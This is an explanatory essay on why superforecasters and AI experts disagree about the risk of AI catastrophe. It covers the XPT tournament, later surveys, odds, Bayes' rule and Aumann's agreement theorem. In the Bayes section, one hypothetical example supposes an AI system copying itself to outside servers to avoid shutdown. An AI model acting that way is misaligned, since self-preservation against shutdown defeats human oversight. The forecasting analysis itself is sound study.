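# Why Well-Informed Forecasters Keep Disagreeing About Catastrophic AI Risk

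## The gap between superforecasters and AI experts

Forecasts of catastrophic AI risk are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by some future date, most often 2100. There are no past cases to count, so forecasters must rely on judgment, and careful, well-informed people disagree widely. In 2023, researchers brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. The worried group put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptical group put it at about 0.1%. Ezra Karger, an economist on the project, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the two groups had hardly moved after 50 to 100 hours of work per person.

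That study grew out of a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The XPT asked AI experts and superforecasters the same precisely worded questions, let them argue, and paid them to be accurate and persuasive. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These results are now dated, since the tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT and panels from 2026 show different results. But it remains the fullest record of the two groups trying and failing to persuade each other.

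### How the tournament worked

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so. The XPT's superforecasters earned their records in tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited the domain experts from universities, think tanks and industry for their knowledge of AI, biological risk, nuclear war or climate change. There were 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some FRI pages, including *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, reverse these two counts, but that cannot be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

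Neither group is a random sample. About 500 people applied, and analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sorted them by publications and work history. In a comment on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quoted the report's finding that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which extinction risk from AI is a prominent concern. Selection may also have skewed the superforecasters. Karger recalled three who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He added that the most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them.

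The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI then merged these into mixed teams and asked for another revision. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and updated a last time. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, and the written record came to more than five million words.

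The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. For short-run questions, FRI put money in escrow to pay out in 2024 and 2030, when the outcomes would be known. To reward persuasion, teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash.

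Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for questions about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. In an earlier experiment, Karger and collaborators split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One had no incentive for accuracy, one earned money for closeness to the true answer, and one earned money for closeness to the forecasts of a set of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the group with no incentive. That experiment used short-run questions, though, and nobody yet knows whether the method also improves forecasts about 2100. The XPT's main results come from participants'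 own beliefs, which FRI collected without accuracy incentives alongside the reciprocal forecasts.

### What the two groups forecast

In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. Any fall of the human population below 5,000 counted as extinction. The medians below come from a write-up by FRI and Rose Hadshar, and the last column divides the experts' median by the superforecasters'.

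| Outcome | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio is smaller for later dates, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about when the danger arrives. It is also smaller for catastrophe than for extinction. Several teams doubted that anything could kill the last few thousand people, citing remote populations that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down and the logistical difficulty of killing billions.

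Over four months of argument, the gap narrowed but did not close. The median AI expert initially put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. The difference fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but both medians went down. If each side had partly convinced the other, the superforecasters' median would have gone up. Karger suggested that the experts' fall might reflect persuasion, or news at the time about growing attention to AI safety. Dropout could also have shifted the medians, since 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. Karger thought those who left would not have updated much anyway, and put little weight on the convergence. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

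Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower risk estimates. The median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of experts on this measure and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. This supports the skeptics less than it seems to, because the top fifth of AI experts was five people, and superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

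### Probabilities, odds and Bayes' rule

A 3% chance of extinction in the twenty-first century is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because the century happens only once. The forecaster is as confident of extinction as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 3 red balls in 100. Degrees of belief can still be better or worse. If someone answers "3%" to many unrelated questions, about 3% of the events should occur, and a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. One common rule, the Brier score, is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

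Scoring does not easily distinguish between small probabilities. If one person says 1% and another says one in a million, the event will very likely not happen and their scores will hardly differ. On the short-run questions that have resolved, the two XPT groups scored nearly the same, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so the results so far do not settle which group to believe about 2100.

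It is also unclear how firmly people hold such numbers. FRI surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. When FRI showed them a few known small probabilities, such as the chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers as "one in so many", their median dropped to one in 30 million. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest figure offered. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities and may give steadier answers, but at the time of the interview nobody had run the test on them.

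Odds are a better scale than percentages for comparing small probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' 3% is 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 to 262, so the experts' odds are roughly eight times as high.

Odds also give the simplest form of Bayes' rule, the rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Write H for a claim and E for some evidence. The probability of H given E is P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

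posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the person's probability for a claim H before considering the evidence E, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, P(E given H) / P(E given not-H), is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an AI system in ordinary use copies itself to outside servers to avoid being shut down, and everyone agrees that such an incident is four times as probable in a world heading for AI extinction as in one that is not. The superforecaster's odds of extinction rise from 1:262 (0.4%) to 4:262 (1.5%), and the expert's rise from 3:97 (3%) to 12:97 (11%). Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 2.6 percentage points to 9.5. The expert's odds are still about eight times the superforecaster's, because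 both were multiplied by four.

The tournament's convergence looks smaller on the same scale. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' odds went from about 13 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

### Three sources of disagreement

Two people who both follow Bayes' rule can give different answers to the same question because they have seen different evidence, started from different priors, or assigned different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. The final probability alone is not enough to tell which. A forecaster at 3% may have started at odds of 1 to 323 and seen evidence that multiplied those odds by ten, or started at 1 to 97 and seen evidence that multiplied them by three.

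When forecasters disagree because they have different evidence, the remedy is to share it. The XPT was built for this, and it sometimes worked. Karger saw participants revise their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. After five million words, there was probably little private evidence left to share, so most of the remaining gap probably has another cause. But the format made sharing difficult. Participants wrote afterwards that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, that many notes looked hastily written, and that a comment thread was the wrong place to dig into assumptions. Knowledge that takes years to acquire, such as a researcher's feel for how fast a technique is improving, may not be possible to convey in a comment thread.

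Sharing more facts leaves different priors in place. Forecasters can argue about the priors themselves, for instance about which past cases AI resembles, or, failing that, wait for shared evidence strong enough to outweigh them. Evidence with an agreed likelihood ratio of 10,000 would take the superforecaster to 97% and the expert to 99.7%, but evidence that strong is unlikely to appear before the catastrophe itself. One XPT result suggests that priors matter. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war, as though they had started from a general view of how fragile the world is. Karger cautions that the pattern has another possible explanation, since someone who expects AI to make engineered pandemics and nuclear war more likely will rate all three risks high without holding such a view. By contrast, forecasters can take a base rate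 for asteroids and other natural causes from the geological record, and the two groups gave nearly identical chances of extinction from these causes by 2100, about 0.004%.

The tournament also offers signs that the two groups read the same evidence differently. They were not far apart on how AI itself would develop: the median expert expected a broadly capable system by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. They split over the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked for extinction risk on the supposition that AI able to substitute fully for human labor had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters went from 0.225% to 1% and experts from 2% to 6%. Granting the technology narrowed a ninefold gap only to a sixfold one. (The expert figures rest on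 fewer than 25 people, and the wording of the question changed slightly.)

Forecasters can also disagree about whose opinion counts as evidence. Karger described an expert who based a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. In effect, the superforecaster gave Ord's estimates a likelihood ratio of one, so they had no effect on the forecast. Both knew about the book, so neither could have settled the argument by giving the other more to read.

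Some of these differences may not be honest differences of judgment. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think it would be puzzling for ideal Bayesian reasoners not to change their forecasts, but less puzzling for people who look for confirmation when they are less likely to be embarrassed. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence covers only the believers, so it does not rule out the same habit among skeptics, whose long-range forecasts also could not be checked for decades.

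When forecasters disagree about what the evidence means, the remedy is to break the forecast into steps. Each side states what it would expect to observe if the other were right, and the two look for the step where their likelihoods differ. The XPT did little of this. It spread its participants over dozens of questions and let them argue as they liked. The first changes on Karger's own list are to ask fewer questions and give the debate more structure.

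## Checking that the forecasts answer the same question

Everyone in the XPT answered the same questions at the same time, so its two groups did disagree. For most forecasts in public debate, we can't be sure that people are answering the same question. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, has suddenly become a mainstream term, and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% for human extinction and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

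Williams sounds more worried than Irving, but may not be. Suppose Williams thought there was an 80% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger. Williams's unconditional estimate would then be 20% of 70%, or 14%.

Two forecasts conflict only if they concern the same event, over the same period, under the same assumptions. The gap between two groups' forecasts also depends on who is in each group and whether each group's figure is a mean or a median.

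### Recent surveys side by side

The closest successor to the XPT is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its respondents include 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, FRI used almost the same definition of AI catastrophe as in the XPT. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives forecasts for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

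The Forecasting Research Institute also puts the question to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which reports the median forecast of four leading models.

Three other surveys use different events. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About half answered a question, with no deadline, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Kauk (2026) put that question word for word to 241 AI models in *Large language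 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The definitions below come from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Assumption | Answer (median unless marked) |
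|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | None | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | Same | Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | Same | Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
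| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO, September 2026 | 4 AI models | Same | None | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | None | 25% by 2100 (mean 34%) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5%, no deadline (mean 16.2%) |
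| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 AI models | Same as AI Impacts | None | 10%, no deadline (mean 10.2%) |
| MIT, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale intangible harm | Business as usual | Mean of at least 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 separate risks |

The choice of mean or median alone can reverse a comparison. In Kauk's study, the AI models' median estimate was twice the human researchers' (10% against 5%), but the researchers' mean was higher (16.2% against 10.2%) because a minority of them gave very high answers.

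### Events

The MIT panel's figures look far more alarming than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, but they are for very different events. LEAP's threshold is the death of ten percent of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, which is about 800 times the MIT threshold for deaths. The MIT definition also counts $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms, as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

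The MIT definition is closer to another LEAP question, about the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%. Experts also gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then. The MIT panel's answers do not look extreme next to that figure.

Readers also can't calculate a total risk from the MIT figures, because the risks overlap. A cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities, for example, could count under several headings. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. With overlapping risks, the true total could be much lower.

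The summit survey and LEAP also cover different events. Only the summit survey counts a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and only LEAP counts a disaster in which AI kills a billion people and civilization recovers. Some summit respondents commented that the event's definition affected their answers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans left. The summit question also names no cause, so extinction from a nuclear war unrelated to AI would count.

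### Horizons

A forecast for 2030 and one for 2100 are easier to compare as annual rates. If p is the probability by the start of a period and q the probability by its end, the average yearly risk in between is about ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) divided by the number of years. For the LEAP experts this gives 0.07% a year up to 2030, 0.09% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.06% from 2050 to 2100, which is nearly flat. For AIRO it gives 0.11%, 0.29% and 0.14%. (These are rough, since the median respondent for one date may not be the median respondent for the next.)

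The AI models and the LEAP experts differ most about the years from 2030 to 2050, when the models forecast a yearly risk more than three times as high as the experts do. Before 2030, the models' forecast is less than twice as high. Comparing only the totals for 2100 would not show this.

People may not adjust their answers to the time horizon as much as this arithmetic assumes. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5% both for the version with no deadline and for the version limited to the next hundred years. Either the researchers thought nearly all the risk falls within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the date.

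### Assumptions about AI progress

The expert median for catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous each scenario is and still give different overall forecasts. Suppose both put the risk at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, ignoring anything in between. If one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%, their overall forecasts are 6% and 2.8%. They disagree only about the speed of AI development, so arguing about how an AI system might kill people would not change either forecast.

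AIRO's forecasts of 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 are close to the 5% and 10% that the LEAP experts forecast if progress is rapid. The AI models' forecasts may assume faster progress than the experts' do. They may also reflect newer information, since the models answered three months later, or assign a higher risk to any given level of AI. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

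To separate them, we would need to know how likely each person thinks rapid progress is. For its first LEAP report, FRI asked experts something different, namely what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario was the closest match to reality. FRI can score these forecasts by counting the votes, whereas nobody can say exactly when a loosely described scenario has come true. The average expert's answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, but FRI reported them as the chances that the scenarios would happen by 2030. Readers pointed out the mismatch in November 2025, and FRI corrected the report.

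A forecast of a vote share differs from a probability of winning. Someone who is sure that a candidate will get 45% of the vote in a two-way race gives that candidate almost no chance of winning. Similarly, an expert might be certain that progress will be slow but expect 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so obviously rapid that everyone will vote for it. Both would answer 23%, though the first gives rapid progress no chance. A panelist asked for the "closest match" can also choose the rapid scenario without thinking that it has happened.

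### Who counts as an expert

On several LEAP questions, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major AI harm event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. FRI's summary of the wave gives no superforecaster median for AI catastrophe. Agreement on smaller harms is weak evidence of agreement on catastrophe, since the XPT's groups also agreed more about AI's development than about its dangers.

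Stronger evidence comes from comparing two sets of experts. In 2022 the XPT's 30 or so AI experts gave a median of 12% for AI catastrophe by 2100. In 2026 the LEAP experts gave 5% for nearly the same event. The XPT's superforecasters had given 2.13%, so in ratio terms the LEAP experts are about midway between the XPT's two groups. AI became far more capable between the two surveys, so it's unlikely that experts as a whole became less worried. More likely, FRI recruited different people. Many of the XPT's experts had been to effective altruism meetups. The LEAP panel began with 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

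Within LEAP, profession makes little difference. In the first three waves, FRI compared the expert groups on each question about AI progress, and 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Forecasts seem to depend instead on whether the recruitment favors people who are already worried about AI.

The summit survey is the clearest case. The lowest answer among its 59 respondents was 5%, which is also the LEAP experts' median, although for a different event. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to become a leader in reducing it, or to be invited. Critics also said that the organizers had invited people partly for their outlook and had underrepresented several schools of thought within AI safety. According to the survey's own write-up, the sample probably leans toward people who already think these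 risks deserve attention. The survey does not show what AI experts in general believe, but it is still useful evidence of what people in this field believe, and even their answers range from 5% to 95%.

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, and 15% replied. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think this effect was small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left at the questions about extinction. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5%. Some biases would have lowered the estimate. For example, people who had done their undergraduate study in Asia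 were less likely to respond and gave higher risks when they did.

These checks make it unlikely that activists produced the 5% figure, though they cannot rule out every difference between the 15% who replied and the 85% who did not. They also don't test whether the researchers are good at forecasting. AI Impacts describes the answers as rough estimates.

The number of respondents is even less informative when they are AI models. The 241 models in Kauk's study come from 33 developers, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included published expert surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The same applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's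 *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, so it may well have come across LEAP's results. However accurate the models are on short-run questions, their agreement with human forecasts only weakly confirms those forecasts.

The choice of model also affects the forecast. In AIRO, forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and one of the four models, Claude Opus 5, gave a lower risk than the median LEAP expert. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, with a typical model giving about 7% at the cheapest end and 13% at the most expensive.

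### Wording, rounding and zeros

The remaining AI Impacts version of the extinction question asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. That is a narrower event than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, so its probability cannot be higher, but the median answer was 10%, against 5% for the general question. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A twofold gap between two surveys with different wording may therefore come from the wording alone.

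Very small probabilities are also hard to compare. Seven XPT participants gave exactly zero for human extinction from AI by 2100, and among superforecasters who gave a positive number, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. A zero may mean that the person thinks extinction is impossible, rounded 0.3% down, or saw no point in distinguishing one in a million from zero. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, because under Bayes' rule odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

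Rounding small probabilities to zero has almost no effect on a median as long as the zeros are well under half the answers, because the median depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it. It also has little effect on an ordinary mean, since replacing 0.3% with 0 moves one answer by only 0.3 percentage points. But it has a very large effect on ratios and odds, and therefore on any method that averages them. Dropping the zeros raises the group's estimate, and replacing them with a small number makes the result depend on the number chosen. The sensible course is to try several replacements, such as 0.1%, 0.001% and one in a million, and report whether the conclusion changes.

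### How much of the spread is disagreement

Each forecaster is unsure what will happen, and forecasters also differ from one another. The law of total variance separates these two kinds of uncertainty. For a number such as economic growth in 2030, the total variance is the average variance of the forecasters' individual distributions plus the variance of their means.

For a yes-or-no event the formula is simpler. Let person i give probability pᵢ, and let m be the mean of these probabilities. Someone who thinks the event has probability pᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Then

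m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The left side is the total uncertainty of someone who picks one of the forecasters at random and believes that person. On the right, the first term is the forecasters' own uncertainty and the second is the disagreement between them. The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate each term's share of the total. For example, the forecasts of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points. Their total uncertainty is 0.162 × 0.838 = 0.136, and the disagreement is 0.23² = 0.053, or 39% of the total.

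| Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Share from own uncertainty | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 61% | 39% |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | 34.1% | 24.2 | 74% | 26% |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | 10.2% | 4.6 | 98% | 2% |

Learning which researcher to believe would remove, on average, 39% of a reader's uncertainty. The other 61% would remain because most researchers are themselves unsure. The summit attendees' forecasts have a slightly larger standard deviation than the researchers', but disagreement accounts for a smaller share of the uncertainty because the attendees' probabilities are closer to 50%, which means they are less sure of their own answers.

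Some of the disagreement in the table may be noise. Kauk asked each model the same question five times at each setting and found that only 54% of the variance in single answers came from stable differences between the models and settings. The rest came from variation between repeated answers. AI Impacts asked each researcher its question only once, so we can't tell how much of the researchers' 39% would have appeared if they had answered again a week later.

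The split also understates disagreement about small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters give 25% and 0.1%, like the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023. Their mean is 12.55%, and disagreement makes up only 14% of the total variance. Nearly all the rest is the concerned forecaster's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen. Yet the concerned forecaster's odds are more than 300 times the skeptic's, and the two would choose to spend very different amounts on prevention.

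## When Bayesian theory says people must agree

The concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 knew each other's forecasts and had heard each other's reasons, yet their odds still differed by a factor of more than 300. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from a common prior and follow Bayes' rule cannot keep disagreeing in this way. The proof is sound, so the forecasters must have failed to meet at least one of its conditions. Only some of the possible failures could produce a gap that large.

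### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) starts from a list of possible states of the world. Each state describes everything relevant, including what each person has learned. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which AI causes a catastrophe. Two people, here called Ana and Ben, have a common prior, meaning they start with the same probability for each state.

A partition represents each person's evidence by dividing the states into cells that do not overlap. Ana learns which of her cells contains the true state, but she can't tell the states inside it apart. Her posterior for an event is the fraction of the cell's probability that lies inside the event.

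The two posteriors are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Aumann's test for this starts with the true state and adds every state that Ana or Ben cannot rule out. It then adds every state that Ana or Ben could not rule out if one of those were true, and repeats until the set, M, stops growing. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state of M. Each step adds whole cells, so M is made up of complete cells of Ana's partition, and also of complete cells of Ben's.

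The theorem is that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event A are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal.

1. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior is a and Ben's is b. Then Ana's posterior is a in every state of M.
2. In each of Ana's cells C inside M, the definition of a posterior gives P(A and C) = a × P(C).
3. Ana's cells fill M without overlapping, so adding up these equations gives P(A and M) = a × P(M). In other words, a is the probability of A given M.
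4. The same steps with Ben's cells show that b is also the probability of A given M, so a = b.

Step 4 depends on the common prior. If Ana and Ben had different priors, each would calculate the "probability of A given M" from a different prior, and the two numbers could differ. The theorem holds whatever their evidence is, even if Ana is an AI researcher and Ben is an expert on wars, with no evidence in common.

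Common knowledge is a stronger condition than knowing each other's forecasts, as Aumann showed with an example that has four equally likely states. Ana learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Ben learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. They are forecasting the event {1, 4}, and the true state is 1, so Ana's posterior is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Ana knows Ben's forecast because he would be at 1/3 in both of the states she considers possible. Ben knows Ana's forecast because she would be at 1/2 in every state. But Ben can't rule out state 3, where Ana would not know whether he was at 1/3 or at 1. He therefore doesn't know that she knows his forecast, so it is not common knowledge, and the two can go on disagreeing.

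The disagreement ends if they talk. When Ben announces 1/3, both can rule out state 4. When Ana then announces 1/2, Ben can rule out state 3, because she would have announced 0 there, and his forecast moves to 1/2.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people will always end up agreeing on the probability of an event if they have a common prior, their private information can take only finitely many forms, and they take turns announcing their current probabilities.

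Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Ana's information divides them into the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, while Ben's divides them into {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4}, and the true state is 1.

| Turn | Speaker | States the speaker considers possible | Announcement | What the listener can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where Ana would have said 0 |
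| 2 | Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where Ben would have said 0 |
| 3 | Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4, where Ana would have said 1 |
| 4 | Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing |
| 5 | Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing |

Ben changes his forecast because of the third turn, when Ana repeats hers. His announcement of 1/2 has left only states 1 to 4. If the true state were 4, Ana would have started with states 4, 5 and 6, ruled out 5 and 6 after hearing Ben, and become certain of the event. Since she still says 1/3, Ben can rule out state 4, and he adopts her forecast in full rather than averaging the two.

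Anyone who heard only the first three turns might conclude that neither person was listening, and other dialogues in this model can look much worse. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall their earlier finding that two people may repeat the same conflicting forecasts for any number of turns and then suddenly agree. They also prove that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the opening of a rational dialogue, provided that neither person rejects the other's claim of certainty. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. So forecasts that hardly moved do not, on their own, prove that the forecasters had different priors or reasoned badly.

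It is still strong evidence, because dialogues like these need carefully arranged cells. The 1982 paper also shows that for almost every prior, a single exchange is enough for the two people to reach the forecast they would have made by pooling all their evidence. A review of the paper on the forum LessWrong, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, illustrates this with dice. Ana and Ben each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although showing each other the dice would settle the question. If the dice are instead slightly uneven, so that each face has a different probability and a six comes up 17.0% of the time, Ben knows that Ana rolled a six when she says 17.0%.

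People don't forecast with that precision. Someone who says "3%" could have reached that figure from many different bodies of evidence, so the listener can't infer from the number what the speaker has seen. The review likewise argues that most people who hear that a colleague is at 70% don't know what evidence would have produced that number, and need to hear the evidence itself.

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example of Aumann's, Ana and Ben initially consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each sees some private tosses. Ana's probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 whether she has seen one head or three heads and a tail. If Ben knows that she saw a single toss, he can infer the result from her probability and combine it with his own tosses. If he doesn't know how many tosses she saw, he has to weigh the possibilities, and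 Aumann notes that he may be inclined to give his own tosses more weight. Likewise, a list of forecasts doesn't distinguish a 3% risk of extinction estimated after ten years of research from one estimated after an afternoon's reading.

People can agree completely without getting closer to the truth. In their survey of this literature, *Agreeing to Disagree*, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) describe two scientists who both initially give a hypothesis a 75% probability. After running separate experiments, one raises the estimate to 86% and the other lowers it to 71%. They then exchange forecasts until they agree on 78%. The hypothesis is false, and although both scientists reasoned correctly, their evidence happened to be misleading.

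### How many messages agreement takes

A finite dialogue could still be too long to be practical. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their forecasts will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. The bound does not depend on how much evidence they have.

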